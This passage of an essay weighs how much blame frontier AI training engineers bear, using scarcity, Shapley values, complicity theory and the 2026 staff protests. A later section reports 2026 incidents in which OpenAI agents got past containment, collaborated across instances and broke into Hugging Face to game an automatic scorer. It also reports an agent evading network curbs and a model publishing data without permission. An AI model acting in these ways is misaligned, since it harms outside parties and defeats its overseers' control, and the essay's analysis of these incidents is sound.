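Pay depends on how much money is at stake as well as on how few people can do the job. If OpenAI spent a fifth of its roughly $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on training, an engineer who made training 1 per cent more efficient would save the company $100 million a year. OpenAI could then afford to pay her very well even if her methods were fairly ordinary. But if a thousand other people could make the same saving, they would compete for the job and the pay would fall. So a very large package suggests that the employer thinks few people would do as well. The employer may be wrong, since Meta, for example, could not observe how it would have done without hiring Pang.

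Rivalry pushes pay up further. Suppose an engineer would bring a lab $30 million through faster training, and the lab would also lose $20 million in sales if a rival hired her instead. The lab should then be willing to pay her up to $50 million, but $20 million of that is for keeping her away from the rival. That part reflects what one company would lose to another, so it is irrelevant to someone worried about how fast the whole industry is moving. A new employer may also have to replace the shares a recruit gives up by leaving her old job, which raises pay for reasons unrelated to skill.

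Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Labs spend heavily on experiments, and some of them fail. A researcher who saw those failures knows which ideas to avoid, so a rival that hires her can skip some of them even if she brings no documents. California, where many of the labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids her to hand over confidential information, but it is hard to separate that information from the judgment she developed on the job.

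This kind of scarcity comes from secrecy. If the engineer's former employer published its failed experiments, her market value would fall, though she would be as skilled as before. It would be strange if publication also made her less guilty.

### The same work with 120 times the effect

Pay is therefore a rough guide to scarcity. A more direct measure is how long a training run would be delayed if a particular person left. Here are invented figures for two engineers who do the same work equally well, one at a lab where several people could take over and the other at a lab where nobody could.

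| If she leaves | Probability that the run slips | Length of the delay | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 0.02 | 1 week | 0.02 weeks |
| Hard to replace | 0.30 | 8 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The first engineer's departure delays her lab by about three hours on average, and the second's by about 17 days. A delay is 15 times as likely in the second case and lasts eight times as long, so the average delay is 120 times as large, although the two women write the same code and work the same hours. If frontier development is wrong because it leaves too little time for precautions, the second engineer reduces that time by about 17 days on average by staying. She deserves thanks if the development is good, because she brings its benefits forward by the same amount.

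Both figures assume that she gives up frontier work. An engineer who goes to a competitor slows one lab down and speeds another up. When Pang moved from Meta to OpenAI, the industry as a whole may have lost only the working time he missed while changing jobs.

The Shapley value gives another view of scarcity. It is the share of possible arrival orders in which a person's arrival completes a working team. A training run might need one numerical specialist, whom nobody can replace, and any one of three interchangeable network engineers. These four people can arrive in 24 orders. The specialist completes the team in the 18 orders where at least one engineer arrives before her, so her value is 18/24, or 3/4. In the other six orders she arrives first, and the next engineer to arrive completes the team. Each engineer does so in two of these orders, so each has a value of 2/24, or 1/12.

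The specialist therefore gets nine times as much as a colleague. But the shares change as soon as the company hires someone else.

| Staff available | Each specialist | Each network engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 specialist, 3 network engineers | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 1 specialist, 9 network engineers | 9/10 | 1/90 |
| 2 specialists, 3 network engineers | 3/10 | 2/15 |

The specialist's share rises from 75 to 90 per cent if the company hires six more network engineers, and drops to 30 per cent if it hires a second specialist instead. Her work is the same in every case, and she may never have met any of the new people.

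### Whether the larger effect makes her more to blame

The table shows why someone would leave scarcity out of blame altogether. How many people share a skill depends on universities, immigration officials, rival companies and chance. Suppose that two specialists work at the lab and one retires. The other's share more than doubles, but it seems absurd that her colleague's retirement has made her a worse person.

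Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" compares two lorry drivers who have neglected to check their brakes. One kills a child who runs into the road, and the other meets no child and gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver more, yet they also believe that nobody should be blamed for what they can't control. Nagel thought that these beliefs conflict and that neither is easy to give up. He also pointed out that luck affects the situations people find themselves in, as well as the results of what they do. Whether an engineer's skills are scarce is mostly luck of the first kind.

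But once she knows about it, she can take it into account when she chooses what to do. Driving fast past a school as the children come out is worse than driving equally fast along an empty road at midnight. The number of children on the pavement is also a fact about other people, and the driver didn't put them there, but he can see them. Similarly, if the specialist knows after her colleague retires that the run would slip by eight weeks without her, she decides to stay knowing that her choice has a much larger effect than it would have had the month before. On Lepora and Goodin's account, what she foresees affects how much she is to blame.

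High pay is evidence that an engineer knew her skills were scarce. If she accepted a nine-figure offer, she can't easily claim afterwards that she thought anybody could do the job. She could say that the company overpaid her, which does happen, or that it mostly wanted to spite a rival.

The comparison with the driver is imperfect because the children would have been safe if he had stayed at home. If the replaceable engineer stays at home, somebody else finishes the run three hours late, and the model still poses whatever danger it would have posed. The scarce engineer is therefore far more to blame if blame depends on the difference a person makes. Someone who thinks it depends on taking part, as in a firing squad whose bullets strike together, will judge the two engineers much the same because they do the same thing.

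In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees build on the NESS test by comparing how often each person's act is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. In the original example, each of the smallest teams that can do the job consists of the specialist and one of the three network engineers. The specialist belongs to all three teams and each engineer to one. On a simple version of the count, the specialist holds three of the six places, or 1/2, and each engineer holds one, or 1/6.

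The specialist's figure is still higher, but only by three to one, compared with nine to one on the Shapley value and 120 to one in the delay example, which used different facts. A judge who wanted to multiply someone's guilt by one of these ratios would first have to justify choosing it over the others. The ratios describe how much depended on each person, and reasonable methods of measuring that give different ratios.

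In a later paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Braham and van Hees add that a person who contributed to an outcome is responsible for it only if she had another option that would have made her less likely to contribute. Both engineers in the delay example meet this condition, because each could have taken a job elsewhere. The first engineer had that option even though a colleague would have stepped in.

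Michael Zimmerman's distinction about moral luck seems to fit the engineers better than any of the ratios. In his view, a driver who neglects his brakes and kills someone is responsible for more things than a driver who neglects them and kills no one, but he is not more blameworthy. Similarly, the scarce engineer may be responsible for 17 days of lost time and her replaceable counterpart for only three hours. If neither knew how scarce she was, they are equally blameworthy. If the scarce engineer did know, she accepted a larger risk on other people's behalf, which makes her conduct somewhat worse, but not 120 times worse. Her motives, her skill and the nature of her work were no different.

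The specialist also shouldn't be able to escape blame by making herself replaceable. If she trains two juniors to do everything she does, her Shapley value falls from 3/4 to 1/6, even though the lab has become harder to stop. A sensible judgement would look at her whole career and count training the juniors as another contribution, perhaps her biggest.

### What scarce engineers owe now

Blame depends on what someone has already done. An engineer with scarce skills may deserve little blame and still have stronger duties than her colleagues from now on, because she can do more. Similarly, a doctor on a flight isn't responsible for another passenger's heart attack, but she has a stronger duty to help than the other passengers do.

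The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in her work on sweatshops. Someone who buys a cheap shirt takes part in a system that harms the people who make the shirts, though the buyer has usually done nothing a court could punish. Young thought everyone who takes part shares a duty to change the system. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their collective ability, meaning how easily they can act through existing groups.

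A run lead who decides what the lab trains has considerable power over the pace of development, and the network engineer has much less. Both are privileged by most people's standards. Someone who has earned $1.5 million a year can live without a salary for a while, although unvested shares give her a reason to stay. Her interests conflict, because she would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, but her shares rise in value if the company wins the race. Her collective ability is unusually strong because the people she would need to persuade sit nearby and are mostly in the same group chats.

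Young was writing about unjust systems. If frontier development is not unjust, an engineer has no duty of this sort to slow it down, and one with scarce skills might even have a reason not to leave useful work. That engineer could still have a duty to the public to object to something narrower, such as a release without proper testing.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2020 that AI staff had real bargaining power because companies wanted to hire far more of them than they could find. One of the best examples at the time was the protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Wages have risen a lot since then, and the companies have more at stake.

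Some people now make the same argument about frontier training. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that labs behave better partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has a reason to stress its successes. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, goes further, claiming that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave.

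As Alexander explains, US labour law gives staff only limited protection. It stops a company from dismissing them for organising or for striking over working conditions. Staff who strike over something else can lose that protection, and a company may hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards. He expects scarcity to protect top researchers better than the law would. Run leads would have to rely on that scarcity, because the law doesn't cover supervisors.

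Acting together also changes how much a single refusal can achieve. Suppose that twelve people understand a lab's pretraining software and that the lab needs eight of them to carry out a run. One resignation makes no difference, but five would stop the run. Now suppose one of the twelve is deciding whether to join a joint refusal, and each of the other eleven independently has a 50 per cent chance of joining. Her decision determines whether the run goes ahead if exactly four of the others join, which has a probability of 330/2,048, or about 16 per cent. In practice people watch what their colleagues do, and they may all wait for someone else to act. A pledge that takes effect only when five have signed would solve some of this problem, since nobody would have to refuse first.

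### *Pacing the Frontier* and what came after

In July 2026, AI staff jointly signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers named in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* include Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code; the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

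ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a call for the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The signers' central request was milder, that the government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone can sign that without thinking it is time to slow down. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that leaders including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said they supported pacing.

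The letter is hard to interpret as a show of strength by engineers because chief executives signed it too. An engineer who signs beside her own chief executive takes little risk and puts little pressure on him. Asking a government for tools is also very different from refusing to start a training run.

Staff became more direct in September, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that AI workers urged their executives to pause development, and that some joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group formed to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged workers who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their "leverage in staying". Altman told employees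 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. But the companies feared that agreeing among themselves to pause might break competition law. Alexander thinks deals between staff groups at different labs would attract less scrutiny, though he admits that some of his examples may be borderline legal.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside group that investigated the company's agents after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*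 (2026), he says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. OpenAI stands by its decision. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that they were not dismissed for raising concerns. Alexander believes the accusation of leaking was probably false.

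Whoever is right, being skilled and well known did not save their jobs. Training engineers may have bargaining power that safety researchers lack, because a training run cannot continue for long without the people who keep it running, but it can continue, at least for a while, without the people who check whether the model is safe.

The case of Sofia Liguori at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. She objected to the company's military work and, the day after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April, used sick leave and holiday to stop working. But she worked on routing electricity through power grids, so her absence would have had little effect on the Pentagon. She resigned in October, and HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (2026) quotes her regret that she and her colleagues had not gone on strike.

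By November the staff were arguing about whether to leave at all. One strategy, SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), is to quit at once and warn the press and governments. Alexander opposes it as the main plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on, and that resigning publicly has worked. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. He thinks this is in practice the same race as the openly domineering version.

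An engineer's choice to stay or leave matters more when her skills are scarce, whichever side of this dispute is right. If the hard-to-replace engineer leaves, she sets her lab back 2.4 weeks, which is a gain if the lab is reckless but which Alexander would count as a loss if it is careful. She might also do better by staying and bargaining. If she threatened to leave unless the lab paused for four weeks of safety tests, the threat would need at least a 60 per cent chance of success to match the delay from leaving, and she would be helping to train the model in the meantime. These figures exclude her influence on everyone else, which for a famous engineer might be larger than either.

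*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the debate inside the two companies. Many employees doubted that the newest internal models could ever be safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. A few politicians also responded, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

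By early December OpenAI had agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company in some form, and had suggested a way of measuring progress that might help with pacing. Amodei had set out what he wanted from legislation. It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed executives and Congress too. None of these reports describes a group of training engineers refusing to carry out a run, so the power that Belfield and Alexander attribute to them is largely untested.

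### When Claude does the research

Alexander warns that AI could begin to make the staff obsolete as early as 2027, and that they may never have more leverage than they do now.

Karpathy has some of the scarcest skills in the field, and his project at Anthropic, using Claude to speed up pretraining research, may make them less scarce. His manager, Nick Joseph, wrote that he couldn't think of "anyone better suited to do it", in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*.

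At first the effect might be the opposite. If Claude can do the network engineers' work but not the specialist's, the effect is the same as adding network engineers, so the second row of the Shapley table applies and her share rises towards 100 per cent as more are added. A handful of people directing thousands of AI agents would be harder to replace than any engineer is today. Once Claude can do the specialist's work as well, the third row is the closer match, and her share falls sharply. In the delay example, her departure would then delay the lab by three hours instead of 17 days.

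The labs' own reports suggest that the first stage is well under way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration*, also published in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

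Both claims call for some caution, partly because both companies have a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and humans still supervise the work it describes as "led". Its figure covers research and development in general, so the share for pretraining could be higher or lower. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

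If the trend continues, the engineers who automate training research will have an effect that lasts after their own skills stop being scarce, because they will have helped to reduce other engineers' power to delay a run by leaving. An engineer who leaves in 2026 may delay a run by weeks. After enough automation, one who objects just as strongly may delay it by only an afternoon. Those who think frontier development is wrong should count this against the engineers who built the tools, while those who think it is good will see a benefit in a lab that no longer has to stop work when someone is ill.

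## How many decisions lie between training and harm

An engineer who repairs the switch has not attacked a hospital, even if nobody could have replaced her. In the months between her repair and the patients' deaths, her colleagues finish the model, executives decide to release it, and a gang decides to misuse it. If any of them had chosen differently, her repair would have hurt nobody.

Lepora and Goodin's test of proximity concerns an act's place in the causal chain, not its physical distance from the wrong. In an example from *What is complicity?*, a short summary of their framework, the person who fires the rifle in an assassination is closer to the death than the person who obtained the rifle. Lepora and Goodin argue that an act is less certain to end in the wrong if many choices and chance events are still to come, and that this uncertainty reduces the person's responsibility even if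 the plan could not succeed without her.

But if uncertainty is what matters, the number of steps is only a rough guide to it. Ten steps that each have a probability of 0.99 lead to harm with a probability of about 0.90, far higher than a single step with a probability of 0.1. A person ten steps from a harm may therefore bear more responsibility than a person one step away.

### From a pretrained model to a hospital

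After pretraining, the model has to go through reinforcement learning and testing, and the company may respond to the test results by adding safeguards, postponing the release or dropping the model. If executives release it, customers use it directly or through products that other companies build on it. One of these users then has to attempt an attack, and the safeguards have to fail.

Here is the chain with invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

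| Step after pretraining | Probability |
|---|---|
| Colleagues make the model usable | 0.9 |
| The company releases it | 0.8 |
| Someone attempts the attack | 0.1 |
| The safeguards fail | 0.05 |

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.0036, so the pretraining engineer starts a chain that has about a 1 in 280 chance of ending in the attack. The executive who approves the release acts when only the last two steps remain, so the chance at that point is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

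The engineer's figure is 72 per cent of the executive's, even though their jobs seem far apart. Intermediate steps barely lower a person's expected contribution when they are nearly certain to happen, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually intends to finish and sell it. The largest reductions come from the attacker and the safeguards, which affect both figures because they come after both people's work. The same applies to benefits. If doctors use the model to diagnose a disease earlier, the engineer's expected contribution to their patients' recovery is not much smaller than the executive's.

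This figure measures something different from centrality. The centrality of Lab X's training engineers to attacks with Lab X's model is still 100 per cent, even if only one model in 280 ever leads to an attack.

The figure of 0.8 would also be far too high for an experimental model. If the company releases only one in fifty such models, the engineer's figure falls to 0.00009, a fortieth of what it was.

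On the other hand, 0.1 may be far too low for a popular model. Suppose twenty gangs are certain to try. If the safeguards have a separate 5 per cent chance of failing each time, the chance that at least one gang succeeds is about 64 per cent, and the engineer's figure rises to 0.46. If all twenty attempts depend on the same weakness, the chance stays at 5 per cent and her figure is 0.036. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because gangs copy each other's methods and companies repair the weaknesses they discover. In both cases her figure is still 72 per cent of the executive's.

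### When somebody else makes the choice

Many people would say that this arithmetic is irrelevant because the gang chose to attack the hospital. On this view, a later free choice transfers the blame to whoever makes it, however likely that choice was. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a related view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that if one person creates a situation and another freely and knowingly exploits it to do harm, the first has not normally caused the harm.

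The House of Lords reasoned similarly in a 2007 drugs case. A man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges overturned the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had freely chosen to inject himself, but the supplier could still be punished for supplying the drug.

This approach rightly treats people as responsible for what they decide. We can assign a probability both to a worn cable failing and to a criminal giving in to temptation, but we blame only the criminal, because only he made a decision.

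Without some limit, though, it would abolish complicity, because another person's choice nearly always comes between an accomplice's contribution and the harm. A shopkeeper would be blameless for selling a rifle to a man who had just announced that he would shoot his wife. *Epistemic complicity* quotes a more plausible account by the legal philosopher John Gardner, who distinguishes what a person should do in their own right from what they should do as a contribution to other people's acts. On his account, people have to consider how their actions will affect what others do.

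One person's blame also need not reduce another's, so the husband can be fully to blame for the murder while the shopkeeper is to blame for arming him. The free-choice view is still right that these are different wrongs. The engineer would not become a killer even if the attack were certain, but her contribution would be much harder to defend.

The free-choice view is weakest for the first two steps in the table. When colleagues finish the model and executives release it, they are doing what the company trained it for, so the engineer can hardly treat their decisions as interruptions. It would be different if an executive secretly sold the model to the gang.

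The gang's choice is more independent, but it may still be foreseeable. In 1962, boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour. According to the later claim, the officers in charge went to bed, and the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held in 1970 that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, although the boys had acted freely, because the officers were there to control them and an escape from the island by boat was foreseeable.

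A training engineer doesn't control customers and cannot know which of them will attack a hospital. She may know only that somebody among millions will try. That can't be enough to make her complicit, because the same is true of people who make cars, telephones and kitchen knives.

One firm might sell ten million kitchen knives, ten of which are later used to injure people, while another sells a hundred devices for disabling burglar alarms, ten of which lead to injuries during burglaries. Both firms contributed to ten injuries that they could foresee, and only the buyer's choice came between each sale and the injury. Yet hardly anyone would condemn the knife maker. Stopping its sales would take knives away from 9,999,990 harmless owners, while stopping sales of the devices would affect only 90. So being general-purpose helps to justify selling a tool, but it does not add any decisions between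 the maker and the harm.

Like the knives, a frontier model has many harmless uses, but one misuse of a very capable model might injure thousands of people, while one knife can injure only a few. Engineers can also make a model more useful for a particular kind of harm. An RL engineer who sets the model tasks that involve breaking into software is teaching it the skill that the gang needs. Defenders need the same skill to find weaknesses before criminals do, so the work may well be right, but the engineer has to justify that training specifically and can't do so by pointing to the model's other uses.

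### "I didn't make the gun"

Engineers often describe their position much as the knife maker does. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who worked on AI. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents, and all but one were men. The researchers recruited partly through people they already knew, so the study is better evidence of how engineers reason than of how many reason that way.

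Most interviewees accepted that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else, nearly always outside their own team. Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages people to treat the users of their part as another detail they don't need to know about.

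One interviewee compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, placed the final responsibility on the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was closer to the users, but was glad to have program managers as a buffer between those users and his engineers. Widder and Nafus noticed that interviewees often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently.

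Their employers gave them little reason to think otherwise. One man said nobody had given him time in his normal week to think about responsible AI. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

Some did act on what they knew. A client asked one woman's team to track "objects" in videos of garment workers. When she watched the videos, she realised that the software would report people for taking a break. The garment workers worked from six in the morning to nine at night. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client went away.

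Her case is evidence against the idea that the structure of the software settles who is responsible. An engineer can write working code while ignoring what lies outside her module, but that doesn't make it morally acceptable to ignore it. The boundary between modules is also a weaker excuse at a frontier lab than it was for many of the interviewees. The client in the translation case was a separate organisation, whereas an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic works for the company that releases and sells the model.

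The interviews predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed a lot since. The AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently thought the effects of the technology were partly their concern.

The interviewees were partly right about control, because the person who builds a product for one hospital can usually foresee its uses better than the person who trained the underlying model. But the training engineer contributes to many more products. If 500 companies build products on the model and each product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious harm, a product builder can expect to contribute to 0.0001 harms. If the combined probability of completion and release is 0.72, as before, the training engineer can expect to contribute to 500 × 0.0001 × 0.72 = 0.036 harms, or 360 times as many, although more decisions separate her from each one.

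### The shorter chain in 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can hurt people outside the company before the company releases it, contrary to what all these examples assume. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

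METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as OpenAI had set them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

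No customer or criminal took part, and no executive had approved a release. The chain still included many human decisions, all made inside one company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, says that the first signs appeared during training in May, and that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in late June but the run was allowed to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reported that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

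A single safeguard can make a large difference. OpenAI tested the agents without the protections that customers' models have, and later tests showed that ChatGPT's normal settings could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also did not extend its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning to the original tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

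The September incident did less damage, but it happened during training. An agent in an RL run was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert, and OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models.

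In September OpenAI also published reports of six other cases from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one of them, a model put a file of research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. The company said the six reports did not show how often such things happened. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

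The invented example therefore needs a second path, one that doesn't involve a release. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that agents in training or testing try to escape and a 0.05 chance that the containment fails. This path has a probability of 0.005. If the two paths are independent, the engineer's chance of having started a chain that ends in at least one of the harms rises from 0.0036 to about 0.0086. The executive's figure stays at 0.005 because approving a release has no effect on what happened before it. The engineer's figure is now higher than the executive's, although she comes earlier in the original chain. The harms can differ in severity, though, and a break-in at another technology company is much less serious than deaths in a hospital.

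The free-choice view is little help to her on the second path. Most people do not think that an AI agent can bear blame, so the blame cannot pass to the agent. A man who leaves his gate open cannot excuse himself by saying that his dog chose to bite the postman. The closest parallel is the officers on the island, who were there to prevent an escape. If staff were careless in containing the agents, they would be negligent themselves, not complicit in a wrong by the agents, even if frontier development as a whole were justified.

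### RL staff, network engineers and pretraining

In these incidents, the work of some training engineers was much closer to harm than that of others. A model doesn't need to search the web, run programs or contact anything outside the cluster during pretraining, but RL for practical tasks usually involves letting it act. The people who design those tasks, build the restricted environments and watch the runs decide what an agent can reach and what earns it a high score.

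Engineers can influence the result in ordinary ways. Before July, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might have removed much of the reason for cheating. The company also found that one training run had reinforced complex forms of cheating as they became more common, which may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July.

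In September, the network restrictions that OpenAI had relied on to keep the agent off the internet failed. OpenAI said that the training already penalised the behaviour correctly. A network engineer could easily work both on a pretraining cluster and on restrictions like these in the same week. When she replaces a switch that connects chips in a pretraining run, many decisions separate her work from any harm. But if she makes a mistake in the rules for what a training environment may connect to, there may be no further human decision before the mistake affects a stranger's computer.

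Closeness to the harm is an awkward measure of guilt here, because the July tests were supposed to show which safeguards the models needed. The staff who ran the tests were closer to the break-in than the pretraining researchers were, but they were doing work that a critic of the labs would want done. Their closeness gives them a stronger duty to take care, and it makes them more to blame only if they were careless.

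If distance from harm is measured by probability, pretraining staff are not much further away than RL staff. Suppose they know there is a 95 per cent chance that the lab will put their model through RL. Their chance of contributing to an escape is then 95 per cent of what it would be if RL were certain. The important difference is that RL staff can change the later probabilities themselves, by fixing a task, tightening a restriction or stopping a run, while pretraining researchers mostly have to rely on them to do so.

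OpenAI's response covers both groups. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a plan for improving alignment, with separate headings for pretraining, RL, and evaluation. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If others adopt the idea, whoever signs that document will be making a public safety decision months before anyone considers a release.

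The run lead is also close to the harm through what the model was trained to do. CyberScoop quotes the technical report as saying that the company had trained the model to advance persistence and collaboration between agents. Both are useful in an assistant that works on long projects, but they also help explain why agents with impossible tasks kept going and worked together. Whoever chose those aims had more influence on the incident than the many people who kept the chips running.

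### A loss with no last act

Gradual disempowerment happens through many separate changes, with no single event like the break-in at Hugging Face. An insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, a ministry automates its decisions about benefits, and a political party finds that it needs fewer volunteers. If ordinary people eventually have little influence left, nobody will be able to name the day they lost it, which makes it hard to say how many decisions lay between anyone's work and the harm.

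The chain is long, but that alone does not make the outcome unlikely. If each of twenty steps has a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them happen is about 36 per cent, a hundred times the engineer's original figure for the hospital attack. Competition could make each step that likely, since an insurer that keeps its claims staff may lose customers to one that does not.

Competition also makes each contribution less necessary, which is a problem for the critic. If a dozen labs would supply the insurer, an engineer at one of them can correctly say that the claims staff would have lost their jobs even if she had not taken part. Katz finds this difficulty in causal definitions of complicity, and it is worse here than in a single attack, because the more certain the process is, the less the outcome depends on any one participant.

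Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they help cause it. On this view, the engineer could not excuse herself by pointing to the other labs. But the manager who buys the software also participates, and so perhaps does the customer who chooses the cheaper insurance. A principle that blames all of them would need some further way to distinguish between them.

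In Lepora and Goodin's example of the bombing of Dresden, hundreds of planes took part, and the city might have burned in the same way without any one of them. They suggest that the pilots' acts together made up the firebombing, so each pilot took part in the wrong itself. But the pilots had a common target and orders to attack it, while the insurer, the ministry and the party also lack a common plan, and each might be sorry to learn what the others were doing. The labs come closer to having a common plan if they all set out to build systems that can replace most human work.

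Lepora and Goodin also point out that an act committed after one wrong can help sustain the practice and so contribute to the next wrong. This may fit gradual disempowerment better than a chain of decisions that ends in a single harm. An engineer who trains a new model in 2030 would be too late to affect the jobs and votes that had already stopped mattering, but her work could contribute to the loss of those that still mattered. She would also have seen what the previous models had done.

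## Whether trained weights are permanent

If nobody can undo an engineer's contribution, it may matter a great deal even when many decisions separate it from any harm. Trained weights look like a good example, because a company can use the results of a few months' training for years. A critic might say that the engineers have made something that nobody can now get rid of.

Lepora and Goodin, though, argue that an irreversible act matters because it may lock in later steps, so it can strongly influence the outcome even from far back in the causal chain. A general who burns the bridges behind his army has more or less ensured that his soldiers will fight, even if thousands of decisions remain before the battle ends.

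How long trained weights last doesn't determine how much they influence later decisions. Weights that sit on a disk for decades lock in nothing if nobody ever runs them. If the company deletes the weights after a month, investors may already have agreed to pay for a much larger cluster because of them.

A rough measure of lock-in is how likely the harm would still be if the company's leaders changed their minds the day after a run finished. If their chance of failing to prevent it was 1 per cent before the run and is 2 per cent afterwards, finishing the run locked in very little, even if the harm is quite likely when nobody changes their mind.

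### The file, the copies, the know-how and the customers

At least four things can outlast a training run, and different people are responsible for each.

| What may last | Who makes it last | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The file of weights | Company leaders who decide to keep it | Erasing it and its backups |
| Copies outside the lab | Executives who publish the weights, or thieves | Finding and erasing every copy |
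| Know-how | Engineers who record it, publish it or change jobs | Very little, though it goes out of date |
| Dependence on the model | Executives, customers and the engineers who build successors from it | A replacement, or accepting the loss |

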